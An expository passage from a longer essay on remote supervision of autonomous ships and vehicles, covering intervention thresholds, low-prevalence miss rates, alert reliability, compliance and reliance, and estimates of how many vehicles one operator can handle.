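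An operator can also create a hazard where there was none, as two officers did in the Norwegian simulator when they steered into close-quarters situations. Even a small chance of this matters. If a miss means a loss of 200 units and 1 needless intervention in 200 leads to an accident just as bad, the average loss from a needless intervention doubles from 1 unit to 2.

An unnecessary intervention does additional harm when the operator supervises several vehicles, because it takes her attention away from the others. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes the same problem in a different job, where a searcher who mistakes a harmless object for an explosive is slower to deal with the real explosive. Let *a* be the probability that an unnecessary intervention on one ship makes the shore operator miss a needed one on another. The total expected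 loss from the unnecessary intervention is then *U* + *aM*.

Suppose she supervises six ships, and a needless intervention takes five minutes, leaving the other five unsupervised for a total of 25 ship-minutes. If each of them needs help about once every 28 hours, and she misses any call for help during that time, *a* is about 1.5 per cent. With *M* at 200 and *U* at 1, the needless intervention now carries a loss of 4 units. A miss is then only 50 times as bad, which puts her in the right-hand column of the table instead of the left-hand one.

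With ten other ships, *a* is about 3 per cent, the ratio falls to about 29, and the best c rises to 0.62. Her hit rate at the best cut-off falls from 91 per cent with one ship to 74 per cent with six and 65 per cent with eleven, although she is no worse at judging any single encounter. Some of the extra misses that come with extra vehicles therefore result from a sensible choice of cut-off.

There is also a limit to how readily she should step in. However terrible a miss is, the ratio cannot rise above 1/*a*, because an unnecessary intervention risks the same outcome elsewhere. At an *a* of 1.5 per cent, the limit is about 67. An instruction such as "if in doubt, take control" may be a poor rule for someone supervising six ships, even if it suits someone supervising one.

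This calculation is crude because it counts every call that arises while she is busy as a miss, though some will be able to wait until she is free. (The later section on the number of vehicles covers how long requests wait.) It also ignores the time that needed interventions take, but including it makes little difference here. Locke and Robinson's general formula allows for costs of correct decisions, and if a hit also costs 4 units, β* rises from 1.98 to 2.02.

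A change in the base rate matters more. Crowded water keeps the operator busier, which favours holding back, but it probably also raises the share of cases that need intervention, which favours stepping in. If the base rate doubles from 1 to 2 per cent, β* halves. A centre should work out both effects before it tells operators to step in more or less readily in heavy traffic.

### People move their cut-off too little

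People adjust their readiness to act when the odds or the stakes change, but usually by less than the formula requires. Locke and Robinson call this conservatism, meaning a criterion between neutral and the best value.

Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, measured it in 319 people. Participants saw two squares of dots for 0.3 seconds, one with 100 dots and the other with 85, and chose the one with more. In some rounds, a cue told them that one side was three times as likely to be correct. In others, it told them that a correct answer on one side would earn three points instead of one. Each cue changes β* by a factor of three, so the formula treats them alike.

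Participants adjusted more fully to probability cues than to reward cues. When the cue came before the dots and favoured the left, the median criterion was 0.58 with probability cues, against a best value of 0.76, and 0.19 with reward cues, against a best value of 0.69. People therefore moved about three-quarters of the way to the best value for probabilities and little more than a quarter of the way for rewards. Cues that came after the dots gave a similar pattern. One plausible explanation is that people like to be right. Following a probability cue makes more of their answers correct, while following a reward cue earns more points but makes more of their answers wrong.

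The rarity of trouble gives the operator a reason to hold back, while the harm of a miss gives her a reason to step in. In the example with a ratio of 200, the two nearly cancel. Subtracting ln 200 (5.3) from ln 99 (4.6) and dividing by a d′ of 2 gives the best c, −0.35. If she gave rarity three-quarters of its proper weight and harm only a little over a quarter, her c would be about 1.0, and she would catch only half the cases that need her.

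That is a long extrapolation, from threefold differences to hundredfold ones and from points in an online game to collisions. The participants also got no feedback after each answer. I don't expect the figure of one half to hold in any real control room, but the direction of the error is believable. Telling operators how bad a miss would be may change their decisions less than managers expect.

### Rare trouble is easier to miss

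Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity much more than the effect of stakes. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the displays contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did and 30 per cent when a hundredth did.

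*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion, meaning how much evidence they needed before reporting a target, rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. That is a very large shift for a psychology experiment, but people's ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because the less precise studies tended to report bigger effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results.

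The closest experiment to vehicle supervision used dashboard-camera footage. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed 16 licensed drivers clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard that would require a response. Hazards appeared in 220 of 440 clips in one session and 20 of 500 in another. The drivers learned after every clip whether they had been right.

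| | Hazards in 50% of clips | Hazards in 4% of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards missed | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| c | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| d′ | 2.31 | 2.53 |

The small difference in d′ was not statistically significant, so the drivers saw the hazards about equally well in both sessions but became less willing to report them. Other drivers missed 36.6 per cent of hazards when hazards appeared in 10 per cent of clips, and 56.9 per cent when they appeared in 1 per cent. The last figure is uncertain because that session had only five hazards.

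If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best c at a base rate of 4 per cent and a d′ of 2.53 is ln 24/2.53, or about 1.26. The drivers' c was 0.99, so they behaved roughly as if a miss were twice as bad as a false alarm. That is reasonable in an online test where neither error hurts anyone. The same behaviour would be a serious mistake on a road or at sea, where a miss may be hundreds of times as bad as a false alarm.

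Drivers seem to miss more hazards when hazards are rare, even if those hazards are very dangerous. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) combined these results with danger ratings of the same clips by 48 other drivers. For the most dangerous quarter of the hazards, drivers with full feedback still had a miss rate at least twice as high at 4 per cent prevalence as at 50 per cent. But the gap was smaller in absolute terms, at 12 percentage points compared with 32 for the least dangerous quarter. When drivers could correct a mistaken key press, the gap for the most dangerous quarter shrank to 6 points and was no longer statistically reliable.

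Kosovicheva and colleagues told half of the drivers in the 10 and 1 per cent sessions that people often overlook rare events and to look out for them, but this warning made no significant difference either.

### How much of this carries over to a control room

How much rarity raises the miss rate depends heavily on feedback. Without feedback, drivers in Kosovicheva and colleagues' experiment missed 26.6 per cent of rare hazards and 23.6 per cent of common ones, a difference that could easily be chance. With feedback only on misses, they missed 25.6 and 16.1 per cent. Caruso and colleagues also found a bigger effect in studies that gave feedback after every trial, and they conclude that laboratory studies may overstate the effect for jobs where people seldom learn the outcome.

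A shore operator is in between. When she leaves a ship alone, she usually sees it come through safely, so she keeps getting evidence that restraint was right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that this kind of confirmation raises the criterion. When she takes control, she often can't tell whether the ship would have been safe without her. A taxi assistant who answers a question and goes straight on to the next may learn nothing in either case, so might be less affected by rarity.

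The task also differs, because a third of a second allows only a glimpse, while an operator may have a minute or more to study a chart and replay video. Unlike the drivers, she can check a doubtful impression, and she knows that a miss could sink a ship.

Evidence from working professionals suggests that people still miss rare targets despite long experience and high stakes. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a single session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work, where cancer was rare, than in the session, where half the images showed it. Reading mammograms means searching a static picture, unlike supervising moving vehicles, and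 a special session differs from a normal working day in more than its base rate. But this study is the nearest thing to a field test, and it found the effect in a job where feedback can take years.

I think it is safest to assume that operators will be more reluctant to step in during real service than in any test where trouble is common. Nobody has measured how much more reluctant they would be with ships or taxis. Half of the encounters in the Norwegian simulator needed an intervention, so the officers' readiness there is a poor guide to what they would do if only one encounter in a hundred needed one.

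A control centre can lower the criterion again. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people searched for rare targets in long blocks without feedback, interrupted by short blocks with frequent targets and feedback. They became readier to report targets, and stayed readier when targets were rare again. Regular simulator sessions with frequent real trouble might do the same for operators. The centre should also expect more unnecessary interventions, because this kind of practice changes readiness but not discriminability. Training can also make people too ready to respond, as in a mammography task where feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them report cancer too readily.

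### Acting now or waiting for better evidence

So far we have assumed that the operator judges each case once. In practice she can keep watching, and the picture usually becomes clearer as the ships get closer. Waiting improves her d′ but leaves her less time to step in.

If each minute brings independent evidence, d′ grows with the square root of the time the operator spends looking, so a d′ of 1 after one minute becomes 2 after four. If 1 per cent of cases need intervention, and a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as 200, the best cut-off gives an expected loss per 1,000 cases of about 804 after one minute and 432 after four. Waiting the extra three minutes nearly halves the loss, but any case that needs intervention becomes a miss if the chance to intervene passes in the meantime. On these figures, waiting stops being worthwhile once that happens in more than about a fifth of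 the cases that need intervention.

The operator can decide when to step in as she watches. Early in a long window, she should step in only if the evidence is so strong that further watching is unlikely to change her mind. As the deadline approaches, there is less left to learn, and the strength of evidence she should require falls towards β*. In a short window it falls to β* almost at once, so she should act sooner and on weaker evidence than in a long one.

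How much weaker depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. With a d′ of 1 and a miss 200 times as bad, the best policy is to step in on 89 per cent of the cases that need it and 58 per cent of those that don't. If a miss is only 50 times as bad, the figures are 43 and 12 per cent. When the evidence is poor, the operator should lean towards what she would do with none, which is to act in the first example and leave the ship alone in the second. A short window favours early action only if a miss is bad enough compared with a false alarm.

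The operator can sometimes gain time by telling a ship to slow down. This may do little harm, and she can cancel the order if the danger passes. She can therefore use a lower cut-off for slowing the ship than for taking full manual control, provided that slowing down does not itself confuse the other ship.

This assumes that the operator can start judging as soon as the window opens. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, asked 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. A captain in his cabin resembles a remote operator who has been busy elsewhere, because the ship has been running without him and he must work out what is wrong before he can act.

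The captains estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. Experience made almost no difference. In the most stressful call they could remember, they had needed an average of 3.1 minutes and had 8.1 available, which left about five minutes to decide and manoeuvre. However, some estimates for an emergency were dangerously far above the average. Nine of the 47 captains said they needed five minutes, and the longest answer was ten. A ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles in five minutes.

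These times are recalled rather than measured, and they include the walk to the bridge, which a remote operator doesn't have to make. Wróbel and colleagues cite other research that puts the time at around 20 seconds or more for people already in the control room. But a captain gets a briefing from a colleague, while a remote operator may have only the machine's messages. In the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 captains found the officer's handover effective, but only 18 found the bridge alarms effective.

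Expecting a false alert can slow people further. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants responded to a warning in 0.28 seconds on average when every clip contained a hazard and in 1.67 seconds when only half did. These figures come from separate experiments, so the lower share of clips with hazards may not explain the whole difference.

The windows in the ship-simulator studies described earlier ran from 20 seconds to two minutes. In a two-minute window, an operator who needs 20 seconds to take in the situation has time to make a real decision, but one who needs three minutes will have a d′ close to zero when the window closes. Whether she then takes control or leaves the ship alone depends on her standing instructions, so whoever wrote them in effect makes the decision without having seen the encounter.

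## Setting the alerts that call the operator

An operator with six ships cannot watch them all at once, so she mostly judges the encounters that the software flags. If the software's alert threshold is too high, she won't be alerted to some ships that need her, and if it is too low, harmless encounters will fill her watch.

### Two detectors in series

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, argue that when a person checks the software's alerts, the best threshold for the software alone is not the best one for the software and the person together. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the software the best balance between missed and false alerts. Sorkin and Woods treat the software and the person as two detectors observing the same process, each with its own d′ and criterion. The software alerts, and the person then examines the data and confirms or rejects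 the alert.

The six-ship operator from the previous section shows why. For her, 1 case in 100 needs intervention, and a miss is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention. Suppose that she and the software both have a d′ of 2, that their errors are unrelated, and that she looks only at encounters that trigger an alert. A ship gets help only if the software alerts and she agrees, so the pair's hit rate is the software's hit rate multiplied by hers, and the same goes for the false-alarm rate. In both columns below, she uses the best cut-off for the alerts she receives, and the loss counts one unnecessary intervention as 1.

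| | Best threshold for the software alone | Best threshold for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Needed cases that trigger an alert | 74.5% | 90.5% |
| Harmless cases that trigger an alert | 9.0% | 24.5% |
| Alerts per 1,000 cases | 97 | 252 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 8% | 4% |
| Missed interventions per 1,000 cases | 2.87 | 1.81 |
| Unnecessary interventions per 1,000 cases | 35 | 59 |
| Total loss per 1,000 cases | 178 | 150 |

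The lower threshold is better because the operator can reject a false alert but cannot recover a missed one.

However, the lower threshold gives the operator 155 more alerts to check, and the table counts no loss for the time this takes. In the six-ship example, three-quarters of the loss from an unnecessary intervention came from the five minutes it kept her away from the other ships, so each minute away adds 0.15 units of loss. At that rate, the lower threshold is worse than the higher one if a check takes more than about 70 seconds. If a check takes one minute, the best threshold lies between the two and produces alerts in about 84 per cent of cases that need intervention and 16 per cent of harmless ones.

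Sorkin and Woods allow the two detectors' evidence to be partly correlated, which is realistic for vehicles. If the operator sees only a map of what the car has detected, she can't see a cyclist the car missed, so her judgment adds less than the table implies. Sorkin and Woods conclude that designers can gain a lot by adjusting the software's threshold to the operator's workload.

### Compliance and reliance

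The table also assumes that the operator handles each alert equally well, however many are false. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tested this assumption in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005), using a distinction from Meyer (2001).

*Compliance* is how the operator responds when an alert sounds. A compliant operator drops her other work, looks at the vehicle and acts. After several false alerts, she starts finishing her current task before she looks, and she checks the data before believing the alert. Eventually she may stop responding at all, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect.

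*Reliance* is how the operator behaves when no alert sounds. A reliant operator assumes all is well and gives her full attention to other tasks. If the software has missed trouble before, she starts checking the raw data herself and does her other tasks less well.

In the experiment, 39 student pilots each flew one simulated drone. They navigated, inspected targets through a camera, looked for camouflaged targets along the way, and watched gauges for ten system failures that lasted 30 seconds each. Of the four groups, one had no alerts, one had perfect alerts, and two had alerts that were 60 per cent reliable, with either three false alerts and one missed alert or one false alert and three missed alerts. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect. "Busy" in this table means the failure began while the pilot was inspecting a target.

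| | No alerts | Perfect alerts | Mostly false alerts | Mostly missed alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time from alert to first look when busy | – | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Share of viewing time on gauges when not busy | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Camouflaged targets found when not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

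("Mostly" refers to the alert system's errors. Most of its alerts could still be true.)

False alerts reduced compliance. Busy pilots in the false-alert group took 16 seconds to look at the gauges and responded about 18 seconds later than with perfect alerts. Looking at the gauges later accounted for 11.5 seconds of that delay. Wickens and colleagues attribute the rest to pilots checking whether the alert was true.

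Pilots whose alerts missed some problems relied on them less. When an alert sounded, they looked at the gauges as promptly as pilots with perfect alerts. But in quiet periods they watched the gauges more than pilots who had no alerts at all, and they found fewer camouflaged targets, although the differences in targets found were not statistically reliable.

Busy pilots whose alerts were mostly false caught less than half as many failures as pilots with no alerts. The percentages are uncertain, because each group had only about ten pilots and each pilot faced few failures. But a much smaller drop in compliance would cancel the lower threshold's gain in the worked example. The operator and the software would do better with the higher threshold if the extra alerts led her to ignore, or answer too late, more than 8 per cent of all alerts.

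### How many alerts are true

An operator deciding whether to drop what she is doing and respond to an alert needs to know how likely it is to be true. The share of alerts that are true is their *positive predictive value*, which depends heavily on the base rate.

Suppose a program alerts the operator in 90 per cent of encounters that need help and in 5 per cent of those that don't. In a simulator test with 1,000 encounters, half of which need help, it would give 450 true alerts and 25 false ones, so 95 per cent of its alerts would be true. At sea, where perhaps 10 encounters in 1,000 need help, the same program would give 9 true alerts and about 50 false ones, so only 15 per cent would be true. An operator who learned to trust the alerts in the simulator would find most of them false at sea.

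At the same hit rate, half of the software's alerts at sea would be true only if its false-alert rate fell from 5 per cent to 0.9 per cent. That would require raising its d′ from 2.9 to 3.6.

Some false alerts seem to do less damage than others. Chen and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Lees and Lee of alerts that were legitimate but needed no response in the situation. These alerts increased people's trust and made them more likely to comply with later ones. A ship's system might, for example, alert the operator to a fishing boat that really is crossing ahead but that the ship will clear unaided. The alert counts as false because no help was needed, but the operator can see why it sounded. If the system instead mistakes a radar echo from a wave for a hazard, she has no such reason to keep trusting it. A control centre should therefore count the two kinds separately.

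### Which alert error does more harm

Researchers disagree about whether false alerts affect only compliance and missed alerts affect only reliance. If so, a designer could choose which kind of harm to accept.

Two experiments by Dixon and Wickens in 2006 also used a simulated drone. Chen and colleagues read the results as evidence that the two effects are fairly independent. But in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) thought that false alerts had also reduced reliance in the earlier data. They considered the measures too insensitive to settle the question, so they ran a new experiment.

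Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while reporting when a gauge left a safe range. Checking the gauge took mental arithmetic because the range changed every 30 seconds. The gauge left its range in 40 of the 80 scored trials. One group's alert system signalled all 40 of these failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 harmless trials. Another group's system signalled only 8 of the 40 failures and never gave a false alert. Both systems were right in 60 per cent of trials. With the log-linear correction, they have the same d′, about 1.4, and opposite criteria, so the comparison isolates the effect of the threshold.

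The students' sensitivity (d′) was 2.04 with the system prone to false alerts, 2.61 with the one that missed failures, and 3.03 with no alerts at all. Even before any alert had sounded, students with false alerts steered worse than those with perfect alerts. The system prone to false alerts never missed a failure, so its users had no need to look at the gauge while it was silent, but they evidently did. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alerts damaged both compliance and reliance, and did more harm overall than misses.

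These students reported a failure after 93 per cent of true alerts, but also after 35 per cent of false ones, so the harm did not come from ignoring alerts. They had at least 18 seconds to decide and only one gauge to read, whereas the busy pilots were in the middle of another demanding task.

In a study by Levinthal and Wickens, each participant controlled two or four drones. According to Chen and colleagues, the study compared alerts that were 90 per cent reliable with two kinds that were 60 per cent reliable, one with three false alerts for every missed one and the other with the reverse ratio. Participants with mostly missed alerts complied more and relied less, while those with mostly false alerts complied less and relied more, as Meyer's distinction predicts. But false alerts also slowed responses more than either of the other kinds, and Levinthal and Wickens judged them more disruptive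 overall. Dixon and colleagues, citing what seems to be an earlier report of the same work, also say that false alerts did more harm, but they treat the results as evidence that compliance and reliance are not independent.

A single alert threshold may also suit some operators in a control room better than others. Chen and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Chen and Terrence in which participants rated their own ability to control their attention. False alerts did more harm to those who rated themselves highly, because they stopped using the alerts. Missed alerts did more harm to those who rated themselves poorly, because they relied on the alerts too much.

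Most of this evidence favours fewer false alerts, even if that means more missed ones. But people in these experiments could find trouble without an alert, which is an important reason not to apply the evidence directly to a fleet. The students whose system missed 32 failures caught about 95 per cent of them by reading the gauge. An operator who looks at each ship for ten minutes an hour would catch far fewer, and a taxi assistant who sees only the cars that send requests would catch none. A missed alert therefore does more harm, compared with a false one, when the operator can see less without alerts.

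### Perfect warnings for three or six robots

Even accurate alerts change how people supervise. In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) asked 22 people, mostly students, to watch simulated robots following planned routes on a map. They excluded one participant who chose never to intervene. Every five seconds, a robot strayed from its route. Six seconds later it either returned by itself or stopped, unless the participant redirected it first. Each person supervised three robots in some trials and six in others, with and without warning icons in a list beside the map. Each trial lasted two and a half minutes.

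When participants supervised six robots, warnings reduced the median number of robots they let stop from two to zero. Warnings also shortened the average time to redirect a straying robot by about two seconds with six robots and one second with three.

But more than half of the participants said that when they had warnings, they used the map mainly to steer robots back, not to monitor them. One participant lost track of the other robots by responding to every warning at once. Their reliance on the warnings made sense here because the icons showed every deviation. If the software had missed some deviations, these participants would probably have missed them too.

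The warnings may also have encouraged needless interventions. About 81 per cent of participants said they tried to redirect straying robots themselves without waiting to see whether they would recover, and some would have. However, the robots earned fewer points the longer they were off their routes, so acting at once was the right strategy. A control centre that rewards operators for responding quickly to alerts could produce the same behaviour where it is less appropriate.

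### Are alerts below 70 per cent reliability worse than none?

As a rule of thumb, alerts that are less than about 70 per cent reliable are worse than no alerts. Chen and colleagues take this figure from a review by Wickens and Dixon that pooled the results of many experiments. They also describe cues to target location as ineffective when they are less than roughly 60 to 70 per cent reliable.

The experiments above partly support the rule. Busy pilots did worse with 60 per cent reliable alerts than with none, and so did the students with the gauge, though the difference was statistically significant only for false alerts. But when the pilots were not busy, every group caught every failure, and those with unreliable alerts responded in a little over three seconds, compared with about seven without alerts. The break-even point therefore depends on how busy people are.

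A more basic problem is that these experiments define reliability as the share of all the software's verdicts that are correct, counting silence as a verdict. This is the same as accuracy, which can be high when trouble is rare even if most alerts are false. The software in the example with 59 alerts at sea is about 95 per cent reliable, although 85 per cent of its alerts are false.

The rule still fails when read as a minimum for positive predictive value. The best threshold for the pair in the first table makes only 4 per cent of alerts true, yet it lowers the total loss, at least while checks are quick and the operator keeps answering. Reliability also does not distinguish false alarms from misses, and Dixon and colleagues got clearly different results from two systems that were both 60 per cent reliable.

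The 70 per cent figure is a reasonable warning that poor alerts can make a busy person perform worse than they would without alerts. It can't be used to judge whether a fleet's alerts are good enough, because a control centre needs to know the share of cases needing intervention that trigger an alert and the number of false alerts per operator-hour.

### Grading, ranking and explaining alerts

The software usually has some measure of how bad the situation looks, but an ordinary alert is either on or off, so it discards that information. A graded or "likelihood" alert shows the operator how likely the trouble is to be real.

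In the first table, the best threshold for the pair gave 252 alerts per 1,000 cases. Suppose the software marked an alert as strong if it passed a second, higher threshold that half of the needed cases exceed. About 28 alerts would be strong, and 18 per cent of them would be true. The other 224 would be weak, and fewer than 2 per cent of those would be true. An operator with little time could open the 28 strong alerts first and find more than half of the true alerts.

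Colcombe's dissertation on conflict alerts gives a reason to doubt this theory. It compared alerts with two and three stages and found that more false alerts led to worse tracking and poorer working memory in people's other tasks, even when the alerts were graded. Sounds also tended to pull attention quickly away from other work, so a weak alert still interrupts if it chimes. It would probably be better to show weak alerts silently in a list and use sound only for strong ones, though Colcombe's comparison did not test that arrangement.

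**Ranking vehicles.** Software can also rank the whole fleet by urgency, so that the operator can help the most urgent vehicles first. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a language model that does this for self-driving cars. Each car sends the model a short message describing nearby lanes, nearby objects and their predicted movements, and its planned path. The model returns a description of the scene, an assessment of the plan and an urgency score from 0 to 10. A safe and efficient plan should score 0, a safe but inefficient one 5, and one with an immediate safety problem 10.

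The message is about 40 kilobytes, compared with about 25 megabytes for raw camera images, so it is much more practical to assess many cars continuously. On a set of road scenes with good and deliberately flawed plans, the model had a 19.9 per cent lower rate of intervention failures than a general-purpose model that received written descriptions. Another language model drafted the urgency scores in this dataset, and people then checked them.

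A ranked list still needs a threshold. Somebody must decide how far down the list the operator should go, and whether a car that jumps to the top should interrupt her. The score also doesn't directly measure how much time is left. A car with a score of 8 and ten seconds to spare should come before one with a score of 9 and two minutes. The model took 4.4 seconds on average to respond, which uses up part of a short window.

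More seriously, the model receives only what the car has detected. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, the message will omit the pedestrian, and a dangerous plan may get a low score. The ranking should work best when the car has perceived the scene correctly but planned badly.

**Showing the evidence.** Operators who distrust an alert spend time checking it, as the pilots did. Putting the relevant evidence beside the alert should make that check faster, and FleetAgent's written explanations are meant to do this. Five of Bahodi and colleagues' participants wanted the warnings on the map itself, where they could see the robot straying. Another wanted to see the chance that a robot would recover unaided, which is close to the probability an operator needs to decide whether to step in.

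An explanation can also make the operator's judgement less independent. Chen and colleagues describe experiments by Dzindolet and others in which people used software to help them find targets. Those who saw the software's verdict together with the scene tended to rely on it too much, while those who had to decide first tended to keep their own answer even when the software's was better. If the operator's job is to catch the software's mistakes, a confident explanation of why the car should proceed may do harm. Showing her the approaching vessel, its distance and both projected paths a moment before the software's verdict would keep her more useful as a second detector, but this takes time that she may not have when she must respond quickly.

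### Robots that ask and operators who notice

All these remedies improve alerts for trouble that the software can recognise. For the rest, somebody has to notice.

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied when people intervene to help a robot. Twenty-seven participants watched recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. The robot eventually got stuck or failed to enter an unexplored passage, but never asked for help. Participants could intervene once in each tunnel by giving the robot a new point to drive to. The researchers compared the time of each intervention with a reference time, ten seconds after the robot became stuck.

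The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 people with intermediate experience and the 5 experts, who waited until closer to the reference point. Novices reacted to obvious signs such as stalling or coming close to a wall, while more experienced people gave the robot time to recover. The robot failed in every tunnel, so the experiment could not measure how often novices would interrupt a robot that was about to recover. In a real service, more of their early interventions would probably be unnecessary.

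Having the robot send a request after ten seconds without progress could reproduce some of the experts' timing without anyone watching. This rule would work for a robot wedged in a narrow tunnel, but not for one that keeps moving while exploring the wrong place.

Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Chadwick that included this second kind of failure. Participants supervised one, two or four ground robots, answered the robots' requests for decisions, and had to notice when a robot was working normally but doing the wrong thing for its surroundings. Their limited attention showed most clearly when they had to notice and correct those errors. The robot can't alert the operator to such errors, and the task gets harder as the operator takes on more vehicles.

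Jiang and colleagues conclude that supervision needs both requests from the robot and interventions that the operator starts. This is easy to arrange with one robot, but an operator supervising many has time to notice problems herself only if she isn't too busy answering requests. A low alert threshold produces more requests, so it can cause her to miss problems that trigger no alert.

### How well software predicts a change of control

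An alert is most useful if it comes before the moment when someone has to act. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current models can predict such moments in recordings of everyday driving with driver-assistance systems. The benchmark contains 162 hours of driving by 150 drivers, with nearly 3,600 changes of control between driver and system. Models had to predict whether control would change within the next three seconds, using data that included video of the road and the driver and signals from the car.

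The table gives the share of changes that the models caught at three rates of false alerts per hour of driving.

| | 0.5 per hour | 1 per hour | 2 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver takes control, with pedal and steering inputs visible to the model | 27% | 28% | 32% |
| Driver takes control, predicted at least a second before those inputs begin | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Driver switches the assistance on | 4% | 7% | 12% |

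The models could sometimes detect that a driver had begun to take over, but could rarely predict it. Giving them up to a minute of earlier data did not help much. Wang and colleagues think the recordings lack the necessary information, and suggest measuring drivers' gaze or physiology.

These figures come from driver assistance rather than fleets. The models predicted what a person in the driving seat would do, whether or not the car needed the person to act. Software that calls a remote operator has no video of a driver to use, and it has to predict when the vehicle will be unable to handle a situation. That may be easier in some cases, such as when a road is blocked.

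The false-alert rates are still useful for judging what a fleet could tolerate. A rate of one false alert per hour, which sounds modest for a single car, would give an operator with six vehicles six an hour. At Waymo's ratio of about 43 cars to each agent on duty, an agent would get one about every 84 seconds if all the cars were on the road.

The share of alerts that are true would also be far smaller if vehicles rarely needed help. In the test recordings, drivers took control about 13 times an hour, so a model that caught 28 per cent of these takeovers and gave one false alert per hour would give nearly four true alerts for each false one. If each vehicle needed help only once every 28 hours, as in the six-ship example, and the detection and false alert rates stayed the same, about 1 alert in 100 would be true.

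## Working out how many vehicles one person can handle

Each vehicle added to an operator's fleet brings more alerts, both true and false, and she can deal with only one at a time. The number of vehicles she can handle depends on how often they need her attention, how long she spends each time, and how long they can wait.

### Fan-out

The simplest estimate comes from research on ground robots and uses two times. *Neglect time* is how long a vehicle can run alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and *interaction time* is how long the operator needs to put it right. The number of vehicles she can handle, called *fan-out*, is then

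fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

In the earlier schedule, one operator spends ten minutes an hour on each of six ships. On each visit, according to *Remote Operation Centres for Autonomous Ships*, she would check progress, traffic, weather and the ship's systems. The interaction time is 10 minutes and the neglect time is 50, so fan-out is 60/10, or six.

Six ten-minute visits fill the hour, so if one ship needs twenty minutes, every later visit starts late and the operator has no spare time to catch up. The 50 minutes also come from the visiting schedule rather than from evidence about how long a ship can safely run alone. A ship may be able to do so for days on the open ocean but for only a few minutes in a busy strait, where the same formula would give a fan-out of one or two.

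The formula also assumes that only one vehicle needs help at a time and that the operator notices each problem immediately. If either assumption is wrong, vehicles have to wait for help.

### Adding the time vehicles wait

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, divide waiting into three parts. A vehicle may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one. It may wait because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. And once she turns to it, it waits while she works out what to do. Cummings and Mitchell count this last part as interaction time and add the other two to the formula:

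fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With no waiting, this gives the same answer as before. If each of the six ships waits an average of five minutes for its visit, fan-out falls to 50/15 + 1, or 4.3. With an average wait of ten minutes, it is 3.5.

To find out how long the waits are in practice, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. The drones flew their routes by themselves, but the participants had to change the plans when threats or targets changed, and had to answer questions from a simulated commander. Each participant did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 changes of plan and one with 13. Some worked from a plain table of times, and others had more help. At the highest level of help, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds.

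Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, and working out and entering a solution took 81.5 seconds. But problems the participant had not noticed went unattended for an average of 263.7 seconds. These unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Including waiting reduced the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software, with the smallest reduction for the veto system.

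Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed only when the participant was doing nothing else, so many of the drones were waiting while their operator was free to help. A centre that staffs only for the length of its queue will overlook this kind of delay, which was the largest in the experiment. The figures are rough because only three people used each version of the software, and the researchers judged activity from mouse clicks and time stamps. A participant silently studying the map may have been counted as having noticed nothing.

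Participants did worst with software that predicted busy periods and suggested how to avoid them. They became absorbed in adjusting the future schedule and left drones waiting. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that these participants were not effectively controlling even their four drones.

The revised formula is limited as a planning tool because waiting time depends on the number of vehicles. Waits measured with four drones can't be used to predict the waits with eight without a model of how requests queue. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula only as an upper limit.

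### Requests as a queue

Call centres and hospitals also have to work out how much one person can handle, and the standard tools for this come from queueing theory. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* applies the theory to unmanned vehicles by treating supervision as a flow of tasks through a system.

Let λ be the average number of requests that reach the operator per hour, and μ the number she could answer in an hour if she never stopped. Her *utilisation*, the share of working time in which she is busy with a vehicle, is

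ρ = λ/μ

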